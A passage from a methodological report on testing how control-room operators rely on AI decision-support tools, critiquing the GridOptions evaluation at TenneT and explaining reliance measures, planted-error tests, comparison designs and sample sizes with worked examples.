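The evaluation introduces two scores, each with a maximum of 100. Design accuracy measures how closely the observed steps match the expected ones, and consistency across users measures how similar the operators' sequences are to each other.

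Suppose three operators work through the ten steps in the table. Kim follows them exactly, Lars skips step 20, and Mia does step 17 twice. The evaluation calculates its scores as 100 minus a standard deviation around a reference sequence. It doesn't give the unit, but if the unit is a number of steps, the formula could be:

Score = 100 − √( Σ dᵢ² / (n − 1) )

Here dᵢ is the number of steps by which operator i departs from the reference, and n is the number of operators. The departures are 0, 1 and 1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 99. TenneT's operators reached a consistency of 99.3, which the same formula would give if one of three operators had been off by one step on average.

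On this reading, low scores are almost impossible. If all three operators had skipped half of a 20-step sequence, they would still score 88.

Testers can get a more informative result by counting edits, meaning the steps they would have to add or remove to turn one sequence into another:

Similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer sequence)

| Comparison | Edits | Longer sequence | Similarity |
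|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and Kim | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected and Lars | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Expected and Mia | 1 | 11 | 91 |
| Kim and Lars | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Kim and Mia | 1 | 11 | 91 |
| Lars and Mia | 2 | 11 | 82 |

Design accuracy is the average of the first three rows, 94, and consistency is the average of the last three, 88. If all three operators had skipped step 20, consistency would be 100 and design accuracy 90. The designers could then see that the operators all work the same way, but not the way the designers intended. The published method can't show this difference if it uses the same reference sequence for both scores.

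### How TenneT tested the tool

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part, one at a time, in the control room. In the first round, each filled in a trust and acceptance questionnaire and did a cognitive walkthrough, a step-by-step check of whether users can navigate an interface.

Evaluators usually do a walkthrough on the users' behalf. Usability BoK's *Cognitive Walkthrough* lists four questions to ask at every step: whether users would be aiming for the right result, whether they would notice the control they need, whether they would understand that it leads to that result, and whether the screen would then show them that they are getting closer. TenneT had the operators do the steps themselves, so the results show what real users did. Its walkthrough had 11 parts, each scored as a failure, a partial success with help or a complete success.

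Three of the eight operators came back for a second round. They carried out a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, and then filled in NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale.

| Measure | Operators | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Task success in the walkthrough | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Design accuracy | 3 | 100 |
| Consistency across users | 3 | 99.3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |
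| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |

The walkthrough gives the most solid result. None of the eight operators failed any of their 11 parts. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and two asked for help more often. The test covered every user, so the sample represented TenneT's senior operators at the time. But a walkthrough follows a prescribed path, so it shows that operators can find the right table, not that they would choose a good strategy from it.

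The trust score is harder to interpret. The researchers based their own questionnaire on Madsen and Gregor's and included questions about familiarity with AI tools and acceptance for daily use. The operators had little experience with AI, which could lower the average even if they did not distrust GridOptions. They were neutral about relying on AI, differed in how much transparency they wanted, and were positive about its potential to support their work.

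A workload of 0.0 with no spread means that all three operators chose the best possible answer on all six scales. Comparing schedules for a whole day surely takes some mental effort, so the tasks were probably too easy, or the scale too coarse, to register it. The study presents its results as a baseline for future versions, but since no version can score below zero, this baseline could only show whether a new version is more demanding, not whether it is less demanding.

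Operators also rated the tool's usability very high. The only positive statement they did not rate highly was about how well integrated the tool is, which they scored 3 or 4 out of 5.

The operators also differed more than the published figures suggest. The study reports a standard deviation of 6.1 for task success, but if four of the eight operators scored 100 and the average was 90, the standard deviation must be at least 10. The study also reports a standard deviation of 0.5 for three System Usability Scale scores averaging 91.7. Scores on that scale rise in steps of 2.5, so the standard deviation must be at least 1.2. The averages may still be correct.

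### Who took part and what the tasks left out

The researchers chose two of the three recorded operators for their excellent walkthrough results, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the other measures. They added the third, who had a weaker result, as a check. This is a sensible way to study how practised users work, but it also means that the workload and usability scores come mostly from people who already did well with the tool. Apparently only one of the four operators who needed help in the walkthrough gave these ratings.

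TenneT's operators had also been closely involved in developing GridOptions. The developers wanted the views to fit the way operators already think, and the high scores suggest that they succeeded. Operators with different habits at another company might find the views less natural. The evaluation was also not independent, since its first author led the paper on the tool and one of its co-authors created the Joint Control Framework.

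The most important gap is that no task contained poor AI advice. An operator who checks every strategy critically and one who opens the same tables out of habit would produce the same sequence of clicks, and both would score 100 for design accuracy. As long as the advice is good, both also end up with a good strategy. The study acknowledges this gap and adds that results might differ under stress, and that the operators made too few mistakes to show how well they recover from them.

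Harder tasks could use grid layouts that operators have already rejected. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators possible layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the algorithm. Testers could put some of the rejected layouts among the strategies on the screen and see whether other operators reject them too.

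### Was the expected sequence fixed beforehand?

Design accuracy is only meaningful if the designers wrote down the expected sequence before they saw the recordings, and the evaluation doesn't show that they did. The researchers derived its only sequence from the recordings. They describe this sequence as exactly what the design intended and also use it as the reference for both scores. If the observed sequence is also the reference, the two will always match perfectly.

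The study also reports different scores for consistency and design accuracy, although it gives the same formula and reference for both. Operators sometimes skipped steps 19 and 20, in which they open and read the substation drawing. This lowered consistency to 99.3 but left design accuracy at 100. Perhaps the researchers calculated design accuracy by comparing only the operators' common pattern with the design, ignoring individual departures from that pattern.

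In their earlier paper on GridOptions, Viebahn and colleagues mention the Joint Control Framework only as future work. So the tool's first version probably came before any detailed map of the expected steps, though the team may have made one before recording the operators.

Another weakness is that only six of the 20 steps are actions. Analysts have to infer the other 14, which are perceptions and decisions, from what the operator does, looks at or says. The evaluation doesn't explain how its analysts made these inferences or whether a second person checked them. An analyst who expects operators to identify the congested hours after opening the overview may well record that they did. The six actions also have to happen mostly in this order, because an operator can't read a table before opening it.

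Later work at TenneT offers a way to avoid the circularity. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) sets out expected sequences for a future version of the tool, based partly on think-aloud sessions with operators. In one sequence, the AI detects an unexpected outage and signals that it is urgent. The operator decides to act, looks at the existing plans and asks for a new calculation limited to one region and less than five minutes. The AI presents the results, and the operator chooses a plan. Because these sequences are already public, testers could compare them with recordings of a finished version without being suspected of adjusting the sequences afterwards.

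The new sequences also include steps by the AI and loops in which the operator changes a condition and asks for another calculation. A simple count of edits would penalise an operator who goes through the loop three times when the designers' sequence shows two, so testers would have to decide in advance how many rounds are acceptable.

### Design flaw or expertise?

According to the GridOptions evaluation, a difference between expected and observed steps can point to a design flaw. In its only example, however, the difference points to expertise, since the operators skipped the substation drawing when they already knew the switching actions. The fixed shortlist would have helped them memorize those actions.

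Shortcuts like this are normal among experienced people. Lundberg and Johansson describe how operators can jump from a partly understood situation to a familiar response, and note that some tasks have no strict order. For *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024) worked with operators in air, ship and train traffic control to map demanding situations. The length and complexity of the sequences varied with how the operators framed the situation. A tool may therefore need to accept several sequences instead of one.

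A recording alone often can't show why an operator departed from the expected steps:

| Departure | Possible design flaw | Possible expertise | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the substation drawing | The drawing is hard to find | The operator knows the switching actions | Ask the operator to name them from memory |
| Opens the same table twice | The table is hard to read | The operator is double-checking a narrow margin | See which value the operator returned to |
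| Leaves the tool to open the maintenance log | The tool lacks information it should show | The operator knows what the tool leaves out | Ask what the operator was looking for |

In the last row, both explanations can be true at once. In the test case with the crew in Elm substation, if the designers hadn't thought of the maintenance log, an operator who compares the loadings and confirms Plan B could match the expected sequence perfectly. A colleague who opens the log and removes Elm from the plan would score lower for taking the step that protects the crew. Testers should read design accuracy together with the outcome of the decision, and ask about a departure before counting it as an error.

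Even a shortcut that comes from expertise can be risky. To test this, operators could be shown a strategy they know well with one of its switching actions changed. Those who skip the drawing would miss the change unless the tool highlights it. This matters whenever TenneT revises its shortlist, and it would matter more if the tool began to propose new strategies every day. Faster algorithms could make that practical, and *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents two new ones for day-ahead planning. With new strategies every day, operators would have to look at the drawing for each one, and the times and workload ratings from the shortlist period would no longer apply.

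## Do operators accept good advice and reject bad advice?

The GridOptions evaluation never gave operators poor advice, so it could not show whether they would reject it. To find out, testers need cases in which they know the tool is wrong, and a way to score what operators do.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the operator's final decision matches the tool's advice. It is easy to calculate from a log, but a 90% rate may mean that the tool is very good or that the operator has stopped checking its advice. Acceptance also depends on how familiar the advice looks. In MUFASA, an air traffic project, sixteen controllers accepted advice more often and responded faster when the advice was a disguised replay of their own earlier solutions.

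To judge reliance, testers have to know which advice was correct:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Good reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Good rejection |

This table still can't show whether the advice made any difference. An operator who follows a correct plan may have recognised its quality or may have had the same plan in mind already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask participants to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. This allows two measures:

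Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose two operators, Nora and Otto, each work through 40 cases. The advice is wrong in half of them, and each operator's first answer is wrong in half. The last two columns count how often the final decision follows the advice:

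| First answer | Advice | Cases | Nora follows | Otto follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Correct | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Nora and Otto both have an acceptance rate of 75%, and both change their first answer ten times. But Nora switches to correct advice in 8 of 10 cases (a RAIR of 80%) and resists wrong advice in 8 of 10 (an RSR of 80%), while Otto's RAIR and RSR are both 20%. Each would have got 20 cases right without the tool, but with it Nora gets 26 right and Otto gets 14.

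*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this subject. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched answers, but neither measure would distinguish Nora from Otto.

A published overreliance rate means little without its definition, because studies treat the bottom row of cases differently. Ten of the 22 experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. By that definition, Nora over-relies in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice already agree, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. Nora's overreliance is then 2 in 10, or 20%.

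For a control room, the omitted cases should still be counted separately, because an operator who has misread the situation has less reason to look again when the tool makes the same mistake.

RAIR and RSR are also better kept as separate scores, although *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers combine them as a sum or a ratio. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice, so a sum of the two scores could have shown no change.

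Both measures need many cases. Nora's 80% is based on only ten, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Collecting enough cases is harder with skilled operators, because someone whose first answer is right 90% of the time gets only two chances in 20 to switch to correct advice. Testers will usually have to pool the results of several operators.

### How to plant wrong advice

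Testers plant wrong advice because waiting for a good tool to make mistakes takes too long. In the made-up example at the start of this report, the algorithm was wrong and the operator right on 3 of 100 problems. Collecting ten such cases would take about 330 problems, or almost 140 hours at 25 minutes each.

How often operators accept good advice and reject bad advice affects their results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Their AI classified 86% of reviews correctly, but they selected 16 for each participant so that it was wrong on half of them. When participants who saw only the AI's verdict were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time (RAIR). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 71.9% of the time (RSR). Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice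 and 53.9% after it.

This doesn't mean that the AI would make people worse in ordinary use, where it would be wrong much less often. A rough conversion is possible if p is the share of advice that is correct and h the share of first answers that are correct:

Final accuracy = p · h + p · (1 − h) · RAIR + (1 − p) · h · RSR

The formula assumes that people's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. With p = 0.5 it gives 54%, close to what the experiment found. With p = 0.86 it gives 65%, so the same people would gain about nine percentage points from the advice but still do far worse than the AI alone. The conversion also assumes that people treat advice the same way when errors are rarer, and the 65% figure may be wrong if they don't.

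A planted error should resemble the tool's real mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists some for air traffic control. The AI may solve one conflict but create another, or lack information that the controller has. Real tools also tend to fail more on hard problems, so *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on avoiding ship collisions, made the aid's error rate rise with difficulty.

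Testers can also get realistic errors by using a poorly trained version of the AI. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) did this in a naval game with 26 players. However, the weak AI appeared only in the easy games and the fully trained one only in the others, so the effect of bad advice is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. Testers who use a weak AI also have to check afterwards which pieces of advice were wrong.

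Operators must be able to detect the error with the information in the control room. If testers removed the maintenance log from the Elm test case, operators could reject Plan B only by luck, and a low RSR would not measure their judgement.

Rejecting advice in a test should also take as much effort as it does in real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An operator who has to rebuild a plan by hand does much more work than a participant who clicks "reject", so a test with a reject button could make overreliance look rarer than it is.

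The timing of the first error also matters. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier work in which people relied more heavily on an AI if its first suggestion was correct. Testers can start with several correct cases, as most operators would see with a good tool, and then vary the position of the planted errors between participants. If every error comes at the end, testers can't distinguish overreliance from tiredness.

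After the last case, the testers should begin the debriefing with open questions, before revealing the errors. They should ask operators whether any advice seemed wrong and, if so, when and what they did about it. The answers help distinguish operators who missed an error from those who noticed it but followed the advice anyway. The testers then show which advice they altered and what the real tool would have proposed. Without this explanation, operators may return to the control room with an unjustified distrust of the tool, or remember a bad plan as a good one. In a small team, participants also have to keep the errors secret until their colleagues have finished the test.

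### Do planted errors make operators suspicious?

Frequent errors can make operators distrust all of a tool's advice, which would raise RSR and lower RAIR. A test in which the tool makes many errors is therefore likely to show less overreliance and more underreliance than occurs in daily use.

Telling people that the AI can be wrong seems to have a much weaker effect than one might expect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants judged whether most cells in an image were dark or light. On the type of image for which the AI's advice was wrong, people with the AI made errors 32% of the time if they had been warned and 35% if they had not. People without the AI made errors 4% of the time. If operators respond like these participants, telling them that the tool is imperfect is unlikely to spoil a test. Repeatedly encountering errors may well have a different effect.

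Testers can check whether errors make operators suspicious of the tool by comparing how often operators accept correct advice before and after the first error they notice. If acceptance falls from 95% to 75%, the later cases show how operators treat a tool they have learned to doubt. A better design uses more operators and limits each to one or two errors among a dozen cases. Twelve operators who see two errors each have 24 chances to follow bad advice. If they follow it six times, the estimated rate is 25%, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 47%. The range is actually somewhat wider because two answers from one person are not independent.

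### Does answering first change the task?

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review recorded the participant's own answer before showing the advice. In a real control room, though, the advice is usually on the screen before the operator has reached an answer.

Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may make people think harder and defend their answer. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", design features that make users think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this order with 150 laypeople who judged the guilt of defendants. The expectation was that judging first would reduce compliance with wrong AI support. To the extent that it does, measuring overreliance by asking for a judgement first also reduces it.

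One remedy is to estimate the measures by giving the same cases to two groups, one without the tool and one that sees its advice immediately. Suppose 80% of operators solve a case alone, but only 50% solve it when the tool gives wrong advice. If wrong advice never helps anyone, the estimated RSR is 50 / 80 = 62.5%. On another case, 60% succeed alone and 84% with correct advice. If correct advice never misleads anyone, it raises the success rate by 24 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated RAIR is 24 / 40 = 60%.

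This method describes the group, so it can't show whether a particular operator is an Otto. It also needs more participants than a company with eight senior operators can provide. A compromise is to ask the operator for a rough first answer, such as which line is most worrying and what kind of remedy seems right. This takes 20 seconds and resembles what a colleague might ask anyway.

### Faulty tools in air traffic control and nuclear plants

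*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment as in the brain-signal study described earlier. Each of the 20 professional air traffic controllers handled dense traffic for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft in the sector and up to three conflicts at once.

For the first eight minutes, controllers had several extra tools, including a conflict solver that slightly changed the speed of aircraft in conflict and marked them as handled. For the next eight, they worked without these tools. In the last eight, the tools came back with faults. The conflict solver marked aircraft as handled without solving the conflict, and another tool displayed conflicts that made no sense.

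Performance did not differ significantly between the phases (p = 0.15), nor did the ratings of an expert observer (p = 0.10). Only 16% of the moments of worst performance fell in the faulty phase, about half of what an even spread would give. This might mean that professionals cope well with broken tools, but the performance score makes that hard to judge:

Performance = (expert's rating / controller's own rating) / response time to a pop-up question

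If the expert and the controller both give a 4 and the controller answers the pop-up in four seconds, the score is 0.25. If faulty tools then frustrate the controller, who gives a 2 instead, the score doubles to 0.5 even though the controller handles the traffic no better. The faulty phase also always came last, after controllers had practised for 16 minutes.

The paper gives no error rate for the faulty advice. A direct measure would be the share of conflicts falsely marked as handled that the controller failed to solve in time. These failures are errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system does not report it. RAIR and RSR, as usually applied, cover errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Control-room tests need to measure both kinds of error, because when a tool fails to report an overload, the operator has no advice to reject.

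The nuclear evidence is older and concerns automation more generally. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, to test the theory that a higher degree of automation helps in routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. They concluded that this trade-off does not apply to such complex work. Critics replied that the experiment may have been too small to detect the trade-off and that its measure of situation awareness was unsuitable. Neither the experiment nor the criticism shows how often a crew would follow a wrong recommendation.

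### Error rates from outside the control room

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to discount information that contradicts it. Medicine has some of the clearest figures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

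Experience helped, but even experts did much worse when the suggestions were wrong. The comparison doesn't give an RSR because it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms without suggestions.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) recorded answers before and after the AI's advice. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On these figures, the AI would raise average accuracy if it were right in more than about 26% of cases (4.8 / 18.2). The threshold is 42% for students, who gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice. This kind of average weights all mistakes equally, so it would be a poor basis for approving a tool whose rare errors can black out a city.

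In the military study *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and West Point cadets both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates may be misleadingly low, because the 9.0% is 143 of 1,592 trials, which seem to include trials with correct advice. If half the advice was wrong, the public followed about 18% of the wrong advice.

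Very wrong advice is not necessarily easier to spot. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports on 450 nursing students and 12 nurses who monitored patients remotely. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%, even when participants also saw data that contradicted the prediction. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and lack of effort did not explain this.

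Operators may do better than many of these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, where experts worked on tasks from their own job. Five of the studies that did find it used paid online workers with no stake in the task. However, operators often work against a deadline, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive. The percentages above are useful for deciding how many participants a control-room test needs, but not for predicting its result.

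### When the tool offers several options

GridOptions gives several strategies with evidence for and against each, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a similar approach to reactor faults. The interface shows the most likely diagnosis first and lets the operator open a list of alternatives with confidence levels, reasons and a check of whether the conditions for starting the matching procedure are met. The paper describes the design but doesn't report a test with operators.

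If testers count any choice from such a list as acceptance, almost every decision is an acceptance. If they count only the top option, an operator who compares all three and sensibly picks the last one appears to distrust the tool. It works better to score the final decision against the test case's list of acceptable outcomes, separately for each situation:

| Situation | Share to report |
|---|---|
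| First plan unacceptable, list contains an acceptable option | Operators who end with an acceptable decision |
| First plan acceptable, list contains a tempting bad option | Operators who still end with an acceptable decision |
| No option on the list acceptable | Operators who change an option, make their own plan or hand over in time |

The first two rows correspond to RAIR and RSR. In the Elm test case, Plans A and B fail and Plan C passes. Suppose 24 operators each write down a plan before they see the list, and 14 of them write an unacceptable one. If 7 of those 14 end with an acceptable decision, the first share is 50%. If 8 of the other 10 stay with an acceptable decision, the second share is 80%.

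The 50% is only about 17 points above chance, because an operator who picked at random from the three plans would be right a third of the time. Correcting for chance gives a score of (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 25%, where 0% is what guessing would achieve and 100% is always choosing the right plan.

The best answer in that case, Plan B without the switching in Elm, isn't on the list. An operator who finds it has rejected the tool's advice but used most of it, so recording either "accepted" or "rejected" would be wrong. The log should record whether the operator adopted an option unchanged, edited one, made a new plan or handed over. It should also include the cost, because an operator who gives up the edited Plan B for Plan C still has an acceptable plan, but one that costs €18,000 more.

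Testers can measure how much being listed first affects operators' choices by changing the order of the plans between participants. If 55% choose Plan B when it is listed first and 25% when it is listed third, its position accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. This comparison works only if everything else on the screen, such as confidence levels, stays the same.

The evidence shown beside the options can also be wrong. Raees and Papangelis mention work that extends the measures to cases where correct advice comes with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. In the Elm case, testers could add the false line "no maintenance work affected" to Plan B. An operator who then confirms Plan B may have weighed the evidence properly but trusted the false line, which is a different failure from not reading the evidence.

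More detail doesn't always help people reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode about 40% of wrong advice when it came without explanations and 38% when it came with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting the advice into separate components, which could contradict each other, measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less, while people who used its explanations said they relied on it more. These are correlations, but they are a good reason to log the use of evidence and the use of explanations separately. For GridOptions, that would mean recording whether an operator read the tool's arguments for a strategy and whether they opened the line loadings to check them.

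## Which comparison shows that the AI made the difference?

Suppose operators with an AI tool solve 85% of their test cases. To know whether the tool helped, testers need to know how many the operators would have solved without it, and no operator can meet the same event for the first time twice. Testers therefore need a substitute, and each one can mislead them:

| Comparison | Main threat | Main remedy |
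|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, with and without the tool | One group is better to begin with | Random assignment within each level of experience |
| The same operators in both conditions | They remember the scenario or improve with practice | Matched scenarios in a balanced order |
| Before and after the tool arrives | Something else changes at the same time | A similar control room that doesn't have the tool yet |

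*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which people made decisions with and without an algorithm's advice. The most common design, used in 132 trials, compared separate groups with and without the advice. In 66 trials, the same people worked first in one condition and then in the other, and 52 trials mixed assisted and unassisted cases. Another 21 had people do each task without the AI and then again with it. A second look can improve an answer even without advice, so any improvement in these 21 trials may come partly from the second look rather than from the AI.

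In every design, operators working "without the tool" should still have their usual software. The two conditions should also differ in only one respect. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the AI panel also shortened the recovery procedure, so part of the benefit may have come from shorter instructions, which could be provided without AI.

### Separate groups

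Random assignment makes groups equal on average, but not in every experiment. The volunteers in Amazu and colleagues' study ranged in age from 21 to 61, so a few experienced people in one group could have shifted its results. Testers can reduce this risk by sorting operators by experience and assigning them to groups at random within each level. They can also have everyone complete one scenario without the tool at the start and adjust for that score in the analysis.

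The advantage of separate groups is that nobody sees a scenario twice, which matters because some test cases work only once per operator. An operator who has discovered the crew in Elm substation will probably check the maintenance log in every later session, with or without the tool.

### The same operators in both conditions

If the same operators work in both conditions, differences in skill between them largely cancel out. But people usually do better in their second session. In the following invented example, the tool adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, and practice adds 6 in the second session:

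| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the operators | Without the tool: 60% | With the tool: 76% |
| The other half | With the tool: 70% | Without the tool: 66% |

If all operators started without the tool, testers would see a rise from 60 to 76% and credit the tool with 16 points. Using both orders, known as counterbalancing, gives averages of 73% with the tool and 63% without it, and so the correct difference of 10 points.

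Counterbalancing fails if the first session affects the second more in one order than in the other. Operators who start with the tool may learn something from it that still helps them when they work without it, so their score without the tool rises from 66% to 70%. The estimated benefit then falls to 8 points, although the tool is as good as before. Testers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, as in a smaller experiment with separate groups.

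Matched scenarios solve the memory problem. A second version of the line 14 case could use a different line and a solar forecast but keep the 112% loading and the 20 minutes for the decision. Two versions are never exactly the same difficulty, so half the operators should use the tool on the first version and the other half on the second.

*Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the German Aerospace Center that examined order effects, among other questions. Twelve Austrian controllers guided simulated flights towards Vienna airport. Controllers speak each instruction to the pilot and also have to enter it in the aircraft's label on the radar screen. In some runs the participants typed the entries, and in others an AI filled them in from the controllers' speech. The AI recognised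 92.5% of the instructions and got 2.4% wrong.

With the AI, the number of wrong or missing entries fell by half, and controllers completed more of a secondary task. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings also fell. The abstract describes this decrease as having "a statistical significance of 4.3%", which is a p-value and doesn't show how large the decrease was. The experiment is good evidence that the AI reduces clerical work, but this AI gave no advice, so we can't infer much from it about tools that propose decisions.

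### Before and after

Comparing this year's figures with last year's does not isolate the effect of a new tool, because weather, traffic, staffing and equipment also change. Companies may also buy a tool after an unusually bad period, when some improvement would follow even without the tool.

A better evaluation of the FAA's planning tool SMART could compare changes in delays at airports with and without the tool. In an invented example, the average delay around Washington falls from 14 to 11 minutes per flight after SMART is introduced, while at similar airports without it the average falls from 13 to 12. Delays fall by 3 minutes in Washington and 1 minute elsewhere, so the best estimate of the tool's effect is 2 minutes. This estimate assumes that delays would otherwise have changed equally at both sets of airports, which would not hold if a storm or a new runway affected only one set.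 Introducing the tool at different airports in a random order would make the estimate more reliable, because a single local event could no longer explain all the improvements.

### How many operators does a test need?

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Testers often aim for 80%, with the usual significance threshold of 0.05. For two separate groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

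n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%. With 23 people per group, as at the formaldehyde plant, d = √(15.7 / 23) = 0.83. If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the tool would have to change the average by about 12 points.

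The last column below is for operators who work in both conditions. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their two scores and no order effects:

| True difference, in standard deviations | People in two separate groups | People working in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 × 25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 63 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 2 × 392 | 196 |

The formula slightly understates the smallest difference that a small study can detect, but it still shows why control-room studies so often have the same people work in both conditions. If TenneT's eight senior operators all worked in both conditions, the study could detect a difference of about one standard deviation. If they were split into two groups of four, the difference would have to be twice as large.

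Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do find. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, an experiment with 23 people per group will miss it about six times in ten. When the experiment does detect it, the observed difference has to be at least 0.6 standard deviations to count as significant, so the published figure will be too high. Showing that a dangerous failure is rare takes far more cases than measuring an average difference.

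### An experiment with 34 air traffic controllers

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, and to advice with more explanation. Every controller worked in every condition.

The 34 controllers, in Italy and Sweden, first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, working through each of six scenarios six times. Each scenario lasted two and a half minutes at double speed and contained two aircraft on course to collide. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the controller's own habits, group advice imitated the habits of the controllers as a group, and optimised advice came from an algorithm designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of the controllers' habits.

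The advice also came with three levels of explanation. Controllers saw a line showing the proposed heading, the line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both plus text stating the AI's target distance. With the three kinds of advice, this made nine combinations.

The controllers came back four weeks later in Sweden and six weeks later in Italy. Each now had 18 runs, in which two of the earlier conflicts appeared nine times each, once per combination. The simulated sector was roughly octagonal, so the researchers could rotate it to make a familiar conflict look new. The order followed a Latin square, which places each condition equally often at each position. The researchers excluded two controllers with faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Nine conditions cannot be balanced evenly across 14 people, so some order effects may remain in the Swedish results.

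In each run, an automated agent did the routine work, detected the conflict and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. The controller accepted or changed the proposal, and the simulation paused for ratings. These were the results for agreement with the advice:

| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict A | Optimised rated above personal and group | Personal and optimised rated above group |
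| Conflict B | Ranking depended on the amount of explanation | Personal and group rated above optimised |

The results from Italy and Sweden differ mainly because "optimised" meant something different in each country. In Italy, the optimised advice appeared 20 seconds into the scenario and was designed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it appeared after more than 90 seconds and was designed to keep them about 10.5 nautical miles apart. Swedish controllers could also reject the advice, while Italian controllers could only modify it. Differences between the sites therefore can't show that Italian and Swedish controllers have different preferences.

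The personal advice also had a weakness. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they constructed the advice from patterns in that controller's solutions. They had only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results largely fit this conclusion, but conflict A in Italy contradicts it.

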